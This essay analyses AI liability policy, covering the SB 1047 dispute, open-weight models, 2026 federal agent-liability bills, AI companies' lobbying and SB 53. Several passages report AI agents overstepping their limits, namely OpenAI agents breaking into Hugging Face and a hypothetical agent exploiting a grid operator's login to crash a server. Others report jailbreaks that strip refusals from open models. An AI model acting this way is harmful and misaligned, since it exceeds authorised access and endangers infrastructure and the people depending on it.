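Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, had spent the early summer campaigning against the bill through letters, podcasts and a website. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered their claims one at a time in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Andreessen Horowitz responded in its August letter.

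| The investors' claim | Wiener, July | Andreessen Horowitz, August |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | False: perjury means knowingly lying under oath | Officers would have to swear to judgement calls about risk |
| Start-ups face new liability | False: the bill covers only models costing over $100 million, and people can already sue any developer | Start-ups raise that much, and altering a covered model can also count |
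| Companies will leave California | False: the bill applies to anyone doing business there | The text contains no such condition |
| Ordinary software could fall under the bill | "Not even close", given the thresholds | Terms such as "outputs" have no definition |
| The computing threshold is arbitrary | An understandable concern; a state division could change it after 2027 | The division would have too much discretion |
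| The "kill switch" amounts to a ban on open models | The duty ends once a model leaves the developer's possession | The text exempts only altered copies |

Wiener was right that an honest mistake is not perjury. Andreessen Horowitz still had a good practical objection: lawyers would tell developers to list every conceivable risk, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. Wiener replaced the perjury penalty with civil penalties in August.

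He was less accurate about lawsuits. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then followed. But the July version of the bill still allowed suits before a catastrophe, a power he gave up only in August.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also made a mistake about the bill. It warned that at least three existing models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data). But that threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a covered model, and the firm had counted the power used to train models from scratch. No covered models existed yet, so there were none to fine-tune.

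Wiener argued that his bill added little liability because existing law lets anyone harmed by a model sue its developer, whatever the developer's size. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often block such claims. That is a fair point about customers, but the victims of an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the model's developer.

Wiener accepted that the wording could be improved and that a computing threshold might become outdated. By July he had added the $100 million cost test to protect start-ups, stated that the shutdown duty did not apply once a model left the developer's control, and reserved a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing the new division. He complained that neither firm had said how else to reduce the risk. Andreessen Horowitz in effect answered that criminal law already did so.

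Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, made several of the same points in an open letter to Li. He wrote that the bill did not require developers to predict every use, only to put reasonable safeguards in place against a short list of severe harms, and that companies that could spend $100 million on a training run were "not exactly 'little-tech'". He was right on both points. His comparison with drugs and aircraft, whose makers have to test against set standards, is weaker because those industries have had decades to agree on the tests. He also pressed Li for an alternative, which she had not offered, but that alone doesn't show that SB 1047 would have worked.

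### Copies that nobody can recall

The argument about blame is most persuasive for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see altered copies, repair them or switch them off. An earlier coalition letter on the R Street Institute's site called the bill a "phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier", arguing that no developer would publish a model if it were held responsible for what strangers did with it. The signatories also valued open models for safety research. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, told Goldman that public bodies, charities and research groups also train large models. They have even less money for lawyers than start-ups do.

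Wiener and Marcus replied that the shutdown duty did not apply to models outside the developer's control. The wording of the July text gave Andreessen Horowitz some reason to doubt this, but the final version made it clear. The objection covered more than shutdown, however. Under the final text, the original developer's duty of care also extended to altered copies, unless someone spent at least $10 million and used a great deal of computing power on the alteration, and so became a developer too. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have had to consider it.

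Holding a developer responsible for misuse of its model is easier to defend than it sounds. A developer cannot control what people do to its model, but it can foresee that somebody will strip out the refusals, because people routinely do. It can strip them out itself before release and test what the model can then do, which is a much narrower task than predicting every use. If the stripped model turns out to be good at breaking into industrial control systems, the developer can still withhold the model, an option it loses on publication.

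The drawback is that some models would stay private, and people who defend networks would lose access to them along with the attackers. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, were still making this argument to policymakers in 2026. They asked for open-weight models not to be banned because the models help defenders and make the technology more transparent, according to the Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought open-weight models were more likely to have the opposite effect.

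葉 also reports that Mindgard, a British security company, got past the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is evidence against relying on refusals, but it also supports the objectors' case, because a foreign developer can publish a model without doing business in California. If a comparable foreign model is free to download, keeping a Californian one private prevents very little.

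### One attack on a power grid

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model that refuses harmful requests, then publishes it. A hobbyist spends $5,000 to remove the refusals and posts the altered copy. A criminal group abroad uses that copy to break into a utility's control systems, causing a blackout that does $2 billion in damage.

| | Could they have prevented it? | If the law punishes only misuse | Under SB 1047 | Could they pay? |
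|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Yes | Prison, if police can find and extradite them | The same | Almost certainly not |
| Hobbyist | Perhaps, but someone else would probably have altered the model | Guilty only if they meant to help a crime | The same | No |
| Developer | Only before publishing | No penalty | Penalties if it failed to take reasonable care | Partly |
| Utility | Partly, with better security | No penalty | No duty | Partly, through insurance |

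Attackers should be punished for misuse, and SB 1047 would not have prevented that. But preventing attacks through punishment relies on deterring people who are abroad and do not expect to be caught. The developer and the utility could also have stopped the attack, but a law against misuse gives them no reason to be careful, because they did not intend to help the attackers.

SB 1047 would have made the developer test the model before publishing it and take reasonable care over copies like the hobbyist's. If testing showed that the model could plan such an intrusion, the developer might have kept the weights private. If the developer tested competently and found nothing, it would have owed nothing under the bill, and the bill would have done no good in this case. The same is true if the attackers could have managed as well with ordinary hacking tools.

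The bill was also a poor way to compensate victims. Its penalties, which Andreessen Horowitz called massive, were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation. In this case that is $20 million, or 1 percent of the damage. The attorney general could also have sought damages, but most victims would have needed their own lawsuits, and many would have lost. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue for negligence when they had lost only income. A restaurant that closed for a week in the blackout would probably lose for the same reason.

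### Harm without a misuser

Now suppose there is no attacker. An electricity trader asks an AI agent to find out why prices have risen in one region. The agent reaches a login page at the grid operator, exploits a software flaw to get in and look for the answer, and crashes a server that controls part of the network. The trader's question was lawful, and the agent's developer had not wanted a break-in.

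A law against misuse has no one to punish when an AI agent causes harm in a way that no person intended. A serious crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty mind, but in such a case the act is the software's and no person has the guilty mind. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that an agent can go wrong without malice, since it may pursue its assigned goal by methods that nobody authorised. A person who knowingly did the same would be committing a crime. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, worries that current law could leave nobody liable for some of what agents do, even when the same act by a human would be criminal.

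Other lawyers think the gap is smaller. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considered whether the hacking law could reach a company whose agent acted without direct human instruction. The classic precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program crashed computers across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to crash them. This precedent would help against someone who sends an agent to break in and causes more damage than planned, but much less against the trader, who never meant the agent to break in.

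Civil law is more flexible because a negligence claim does not require intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair practices could both apply, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, altered or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system acted autonomously. A negligence suit over the trader's agent would still depend on whether the developer built it carefully, so an opponent who relies on such existing law is no longer arguing that only misusers should answer for harm.

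SB 1047 covered models that act on their own, but only when they caused a critical harm, and a crashed server would usually fall far short of that.

### Reckless design and reckless deployment

Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed dividing the blame in the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026. According to Roll Call, the plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Hawley argued from product safety, saying that if a company makes a product "in a reckless kind of way" and it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible.

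According to 葉, the bill would amend the hacking law to make an operator criminally and civilly liable for running an agent while knowing that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

In the trader's case, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were reasonable, and the trader would probably owe nothing. If the trader had switched off those safeguards after the agent had broken into another company, the trader could also be liable. The test is harder to apply when a developer runs its own agent, as OpenAI did, because the same company is responsible for both the design and the deployment.

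"Should have known" is the language of negligence, while recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. The test for developers in the 2026 proposal therefore looks stricter than Hawley's description of it, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison. Y Combinator wrongly claimed in 2024 that SB 1047 would jail developers for failing to anticipate misuse, but that claim would be considerably closer to the truth about this proposal.

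Hawley had favoured lawsuits over a new agency since 2023. He had worked with Dick Durbin on the AI LEAD Act of 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, let people bring product liability claims in federal court. Others want to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability, or liability without proof of fault, when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft bill in October that would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Strict liability spares victims from having to prove what a reasonable safeguard would have been, which is hard while there are few agreed tests, but it also makes careful developers pay for accidents they could not have avoided.

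The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be liable for what they build, Stanciuc reports. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz cited existing law as a reason to leave developers alone.

Liability of any kind is weaker when the harm is very large, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of a disaster by *p*, the disaster would cause a loss of *L*, and the company's total wealth is *W*. The precaution is worthwhile for the public if it costs less than *pL*, but for a company liable for the disaster, it is worthwhile only if it costs less than *p* times the smaller of *L* and *W*.

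In the example of the $2 billion blackout, suppose a developer worth $500 million could lower the chance of the blackout by 0.2 percentage points with a $3 million precaution. The precaution would save the public an expected $4 million but save the developer at most $1 million, because the developer can't lose more than it is worth. The threat of a lawsuit therefore wouldn't give it enough reason to pay. A company worth more than $2 billion would take the precaution, though a large enough disaster would exceed its wealth too. Compulsory insurance or a duty to test before release could narrow the gap. SB 1047 proposed a testing duty, but Hawley's liability bill, as reported, doesn't include one.

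### Where punishing the misuser is enough

For many harms, it is still right to hold the misuser responsible. Ng told Goldman that he would love to see regulation to stop nonconsensual deepfake pornography. A law on that use makes sense because police can often identify the person responsible, who has something to lose, and a court can order the images removed. The developer of a general image model may be unable to tell whether the person in a photograph agreed to the picture.

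Customers should also be responsible for choices that only they can make. A factory that connects a language model to heavy machinery, against the developer's instructions, knows far more about the machinery than the developer does. Making the developer pay for the factory's mistake would give the factory less reason to be careful.

Asking too much of developers could also harm users' privacy. The R Street Institute letter quotes eight members of Congress from California, who warned that developers could hardly certify certain outcomes "without undermining the rights of end users, including their privacy rights". To prevent every misuse of a model on its own servers, a developer would have to read a great many private conversations. SB 1047 required much less, but the warning is a good reason to limit developers' duties to a short list of very large harms.

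## Developers that warned of catastrophe and opposed binding rules

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but did not call the dangers the bill addressed speculative. Doing so would have conflicted with the position of its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate in May 2023 to require licenses for the most capable models. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. People on both sides of the argument have since asked why a company that believes AI could cause a catastrophe would oppose a law meant to prevent one.

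### OpenAI's warnings and its lobbying

| Date | On the danger | On the rules |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman asks Congress for a licensing agency and signs the extinction statement | He says OpenAI might leave the EU over the AI Act, then withdraws the threat within days |
| August 2024 | OpenAI supports SB 1047's aim of safe development | It opposes the bill |
| August 2025 | It describes safety standards as part of its mission | It asks Newsom to accept federal agreements or the EU's code in place of state rules |
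| April and May 2026 | It says that reducing the risk of serious harm matters most | It backs an Illinois bill shielding developers from liability for disasters, then disowns the shield |
| August 2026 | It says an unreleased model may be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself | It asks California to strengthen SB 53 |

The European episode is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks. Altman made his threat eight days after testifying, and OpenAI had earlier urged the Commission to regulate applications rather than the technology. But he had asked senators to license only models above a high capability threshold, whereas the European Parliament was about to propose rules for every foundation model. He could consistently support the first and oppose the second. OpenAI also stayed in Europe and had signed the EU's Code of Practice by August 2025.

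Altman's testimony of May 2025 is harder to reconcile with his earlier position. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. A licence is a form of approval, and this approval would have been federal, so a dislike of state laws cannot explain his answer. He may have changed his mind because DeepSeek had shown that January how small the lead was. A small lead is a reason to worry more about delay, but not a reason to think AI less dangerous.

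### The letter of August 2024

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its letter against SB 1047 on 21 August, six days after an Assembly committee had softened the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. If states competed with those agencies for a small pool of specialists, he argued, everyone would be worse protected. He also wrote that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

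For that last point Kwon quoted Lofgren's letter from two weeks earlier, but he did not repeat her claim that there was little scientific evidence of the danger. Lofgren wanted California to deal with deepfakes and discrimination first. Kwon was willing to leave deepfakes and biased hiring to the states because he thought catastrophe was too important for them to handle.

His argument about expertise has some merit, because testing whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified information that a state attorney general does not have. But SB 1047 assigned the testing to developers, and California could have used federal guidance on how to do it.

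The larger weakness was in Kwon's alternative, three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. One would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, and the others would widen access to research computing and pay for AI education. As he described them, none would require a developer to test a model or withhold a dangerous one. He did not mention Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, though it resembled what Altman had requested, or the Romney group's plan for federal oversight of the same risks he listed.

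Wiener answered the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office. He wrote that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right. Kwon did object to having the attorney general and a new state board enforce the bill, but because they were state authorities, and he never argued that the tests were unworkable. Wiener then thanked OpenAI for appearing to concede that the bill's core duties were reasonable, though he was inferring a good deal from its silence. He agreed that Congress should ideally act but pointed out that it had not. On national security, he cited two supporters of the bill, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and a former official who had run the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes.

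A day later, two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely, and Saunders would testify to the Senate the following month. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." They argued that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, so its opposition cast doubt on those promises.

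Much of their letter was about the company's conduct. OpenAI had asked departing employees to give up the right to criticise it or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars, and it had claimed strict security despite a major breach. They conceded that no catastrophe had followed, but said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. Their evidence is therefore much more relevant to whether OpenAI should be trusted with such a system than to when one will exist. They overreached in asserting that OpenAI knew the federal bills were no substitute for SB 1047, since they could not know what its executives believed.

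### Companies with similar worries and different answers

Anthropic also preferred federal rules. In July 2024 it told Wiener that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood, though it thought the bill's core aims worthy. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #40* from the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, the changes Anthropic sought included removing the planned state division, the references to perjury, and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who bought large amounts of computing power. Anthropic also wanted no penalties unless a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

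Wiener accepted many of these changes. On the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei expected serious misuse of AI in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. He pointed out that nothing at the time stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety tests.

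Like Casper and colleagues, Amodei thought the science was too immature for detailed rules, but that this was not a reason to delay regulation. He thought a general duty to have a safety plan, which courts would examine after a disaster, would push companies to pay for the missing research.

Anthropic's record also has flaws. It had asked for enforcement to depend largely on whether harm had occurred, which is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. It also thought the whistleblower protections were too broad, and Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes it requested. Unlike OpenAI, however, it identified the clauses it disliked and revised its verdict on the bill when Wiener amended them.

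The two companies diverged again over SB 53. On 11 August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code (OpenAI, 2025). Such federal agreements were voluntary, so a company could have met a binding state duty through an agreement it was free to leave. OpenAI also warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the state environmental law that it blamed for making housing harder to build.

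When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it repeated that federal rules would be better but said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI had stated the same preference for federal rules but reached the opposite conclusion, so that preference alone cannot explain its position.

By then the bill's opponents had mostly stopped arguing in public. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, reported that they were complaining in Wiener's office about needless paperwork, lost trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, all objections that someone who fully accepted the danger could make.

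Google and Meta also wrote to Senator Scott Wiener with concerns about SB 1047, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop and deploy AI. Google is open to much the same charge of inconsistency as OpenAI, since the head of its AI laboratory signed the extinction statement. The charge applies less to Meta, because neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Yann LeCun, its chief scientist, had signed. But both companies had promised to test their models, and Wiener's office later described SB 53 as turning such promises into law.

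Developers who feared catastrophe did not all take the same side on SB 1047. Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years and was building large models at xAI, called the decision "a tough call" and said California should probably pass the bill, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Microsoft told KQED that it had no position on the bill but would prefer federal legislation.

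### The liability shield in Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill's main effect would be to shield a developer from liability if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did over $1 billion in property damage, including through biological or nuclear weapons. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety plan, and it would lose the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

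OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, again argued against inconsistent state laws and for a federal framework. Quartz (2026) reports that the Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have lapsed if Congress passed such a framework. Governments sometimes limit a hazardous industry's liability. Since 1957, the US has capped what nuclear operators owe after an accident, but operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims. SB 3444 called for a published plan but provided no means of enforcing it. The law professor Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible".

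Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another, SB 3261. SB 3261 would have required public plans for safety and child protection and a system for reporting incidents. It would also have imposed liability when a model seriously harmed a child.

OpenAI retreated within weeks. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (quoted from the newsletter Transformer in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The safe harbour was the bill's most important provision. Hashim reports in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* that the company then promised to do all it could to pass a third bill, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed that bill on 6 July. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), it passed the Illinois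 House unanimously and is the first American law to require outside audits of large frontier developers.

Protection from lawsuits over mass deaths is worth little to a company that thinks such deaths are impossible. If the chance of a $1 billion claim is 1 in 1,000 a year, protection from it is worth $1 million a year to a company that could pay the claim. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 suggests that somebody there thought such deaths were possible, though lawyers often ask for protection from remote risks if it is free.

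### Asking for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face and two years after Kwon's letter, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53. Under the request, which Willing (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*, developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and strengthen their own security throughout development.

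In 2024 OpenAI opposed a state law, arguing that Congress should act first. It later adopted an approach it called "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws while Congress debates, and those laws can become the basis of a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the company as endorsing the nearly identical laws of California, New York and Illinois on that basis. Nair (2026) reported that OpenAI backed four more California bills on 9 September, including one on independent risk assessments.

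One obvious explanation for OpenAI's request for more regulation is commercial. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, said the new duties could form a "moat" because a large company can absorb costs that would slow a newcomer. OpenAI had made the same point to Newsom a year earlier, when it wanted lighter rules. It was also already paying for such safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would make its rivals pay for them too.

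The rules would protect large developers from competition less than Kimura suggests, at least at first, because SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups unless legislators lowered it. Companies just above the threshold have the most to lose. Kimura also thought the safeguards might be needed, and saw no contradiction between that and a commercial advantage.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Brockman donated in his own name, and OpenAI distanced itself from the group in May 2026, so the group's conduct is uncertain evidence of what OpenAI wants.

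Its chief target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post by a supporter, quotes his campaign as saying that the group had pledged $10 million and wanted to "make an example" of him.

Leading the Future told the Associated Press that it supported regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. It did not tell voters that AI catastrophe was a fantasy. The supporter complains in the post that the group's attack advertisements left out AI safety because the group's position was so unpopular. Another possible reason is that voters ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, in a survey Rogelberg cites,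 so an advertisement about it might have been wasted. Either way, the group seems to have judged that the speculation objection would not win votes, though it had a great deal of money and every reason to use that objection.

Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* put the group's spending against Bores at $1.95 million in March, and it reached about $8 million by the primary on 23 June. Groups including Public First Action, which Anthropic partly funds, spent about $19 million supporting him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged $3.5 million more in June.

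Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and on election night he said he would not take his cues from either company. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that favours AI safety laws, who argued that the attacks had lifted Bores from single figures in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, though Calvin is not neutral and $19 million of support must have helped. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million behind Lasher, so nobody can say how much Leading the Future affected the result. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said afterwards that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

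The two camps had also fought each other in an Illinois House primary in March 2026, although Rogelberg writes that they had done so in only one race so far. According to an earlier report by Fortune (2026), a subsidiary of Leading the Future spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., and a rival AI-backed group spent about $1 million against him. Jackson also lost. By late June the safety-minded groups had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and the other side $22 million, but Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that Leading the Future still had a large reserve.

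Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If he is right, the spending also makes those politicians' stated reasons harder to interpret. A legislator who drops a frontier AI bill and says the evidence is thin may mean it, or may be worried about $8 million of advertisements.

### Four explanations

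Companies can oppose a law against a danger they have described themselves for several reasons, and each should leave a different trail.

| If the company... | It would tend to... | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely prefers federal rules | Support a binding federal law, and accept state laws if Congress stalls | Opposed federal approval in 2025; accepted state laws in 2026 | Accepted a state law in 2025 |
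| Objects to particular clauses | Name them, and soften when they change | Named almost none in 2024 | Named them and softened |
| Is protecting its business | Resist new costs, and support rules it already follows | Fits well | Fits partly |
| Uses warnings as marketing | Warn when it is free, and fall silent when caution costs money | Mixed | Mixed |

A sincere preference for federal rules only partly explains OpenAI's actions in 2024 and 2025, because the company backed no comparably binding federal bill in its letter and Altman then opposed federal approval. The 2026 change fits that preference better. The preference itself is respectable, and one national law would spare companies a lot of duplicated work.

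Commercial interest could explain nearly everything OpenAI did, but it could also have explained many other choices. If OpenAI had supported SB 1047, critics could have said that it wanted to burden competitors. Testing the explanation requires a case where safety and profit clearly favoured different choices. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is an imperfect test, because the company said the bill would formalise practices it already followed and stop rivals from gaining by dropping theirs. Its judgement on SB 1047 is a slightly better test, because it welcomed the prospect that developers might share liability for other people's misuse.

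The timing of the warnings counts against the theory that they were only marketing. Altman wrote his sentence about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Saunders and Kokotajlo kept warning after they left the company, when they had no product to promote. In August 2026 OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, until it had stronger security, which would be an expensive step to take only for publicity. A company could still use a belief that some of its staff sincerely hold to make its product sound powerful.

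On the available evidence, OpenAI's opposition in 2024 and 2025 appears to have been mostly commercial, and partly due to a real but weak preference for federal rules. Public statements alone can't settle the question. Board minutes and internal messages would show whether executives described the danger the same way in private. A record of the releases the company delayed, and the revenue it expected to lose by delaying them, would also help.

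### Motive and risk

Before SB 1047 was introduced, opponents of regulation were already arguing that AI companies' warnings served the companies' own interests. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, divided those who warned about AI into sincere believers and "bootleggers", executives who would profit if regulation shut out competitors. Two years later, his firm and OpenAI's president were funding the same super PAC.

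That alliance exposes a conflict between two of the critics' accusations against executives who warn of catastrophe. If the executives want rules that protect them, they should welcome the rules when a legislature offers them, but if they want to impress customers, they should resist. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 supports the second accusation and weakens the first, at least for that bill. A critic who believes in regulatory capture could answer that OpenAI wanted a federal licence and not a state law with penalties, but by 2025 Altman was opposing federal approval too.

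Neither accusation helps much in judging whether the danger is real. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is. Suppose also that a company's leaders would sincerely believe in the danger 70 percent of the time if it were real and 50 percent of the time if it were not. Sincere leaders oppose a costly bill 60 percent of the time, and insincere ones 80 percent. The chance of opposition is then 66 percent (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8) if the danger is real and 70 percent if it is not, so the company's opposition should lower the legislator's estimate only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent.

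When the company opposes the bill, the legislator should lower the chance that its leaders are sincere from 52 to about 45 percent, but the chance that the danger is real only from 10 to about 9.5 percent. These figures are invented. Someone who had trusted executives' judgement more would have to adjust further. The effect is small because sincere people often oppose costly laws too, and because an executive's belief is not strong evidence about biology or computer security.

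The 2024 letter would give a senator good reason to reconsider if he or she had relied entirely on Altman's word in 2023, but almost none if the senator had relied on Bengio, who supported SB 1047 and had no AI company to protect.

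## SB 53 and the RAISE Act: bills rewritten to meet the objection

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), exactly a year later. Legislators had passed both bills, so on the second attempt Wiener most needed to persuade the governor.

### What the veto left open

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom (2024) disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not call the danger speculative. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also made a version of the argument that the law should regulate how AI is used rather than the models themselves. SB 1047 would have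 applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, he wrote, without considering whether anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

These two complaints are in tension, since the first implies that the bill should have covered more models and the second that it should not have been about models at all. He also offered no data for his warning about small models, which was a forecast. But he also said that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and Wiener could try to meet that condition without giving up on regulating developers.

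### Acting without conclusive evidence

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise him on what such a law might look like. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had vocally opposed SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024), so critics of that bill could hardly dismiss the group as Wiener's allies.

The group's June 2025 report took no position on any bill. But Bommasani and colleagues rejected the idea behind the phrase "entirely theoretical", which is that only past harms count as evidence. They also accepted historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and red-teaming as evidence. They argued that medicine can often insist on randomised trials, but the science of evaluating AI is too immature for policymakers to rely on any single method. That is reasonable, though the immaturity of the tests is also a reason to trust any one result less.

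Their historical cases show that companies can have evidence the public lacks, a point mostly missing from the 2024 debate. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies had documented the risks of climate change internally. If AI developers are in a similar position, "there is no adequate evidence" may only mean that nobody outside the company has seen it. Bommasani and colleagues added that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. One weakness is that the dangers in their main cases turned out to be real. A study of false alarms would have helped readers judge how often early warnings deserve belief.

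The growing evidence on weapons and loss of control came mainly from the developers' own test reports, and experts disagreed over whether such harms were months or decades away. The group therefore recommended measures that would produce better evidence, including published safety practices, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting accidents.

### The two bills, duty by duty

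Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations, and his office promoted it by quoting the group's finding that the evidence had grown since March 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which supported the bill, acknowledged more uncertainty. In July 2025 its staff called large-scale misuse and loss of control "more speculative" than harms such as deepfakes and bias, and presented that uncertainty as the problem a disclosure law would address.

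| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it |
| Testing | Assess each model for critical harm before release | Describe the company's own approach and summarise the results at release |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
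| Shutdown | Keep the ability to shut the model down completely | No duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees may report breaches to the state | Protection for employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

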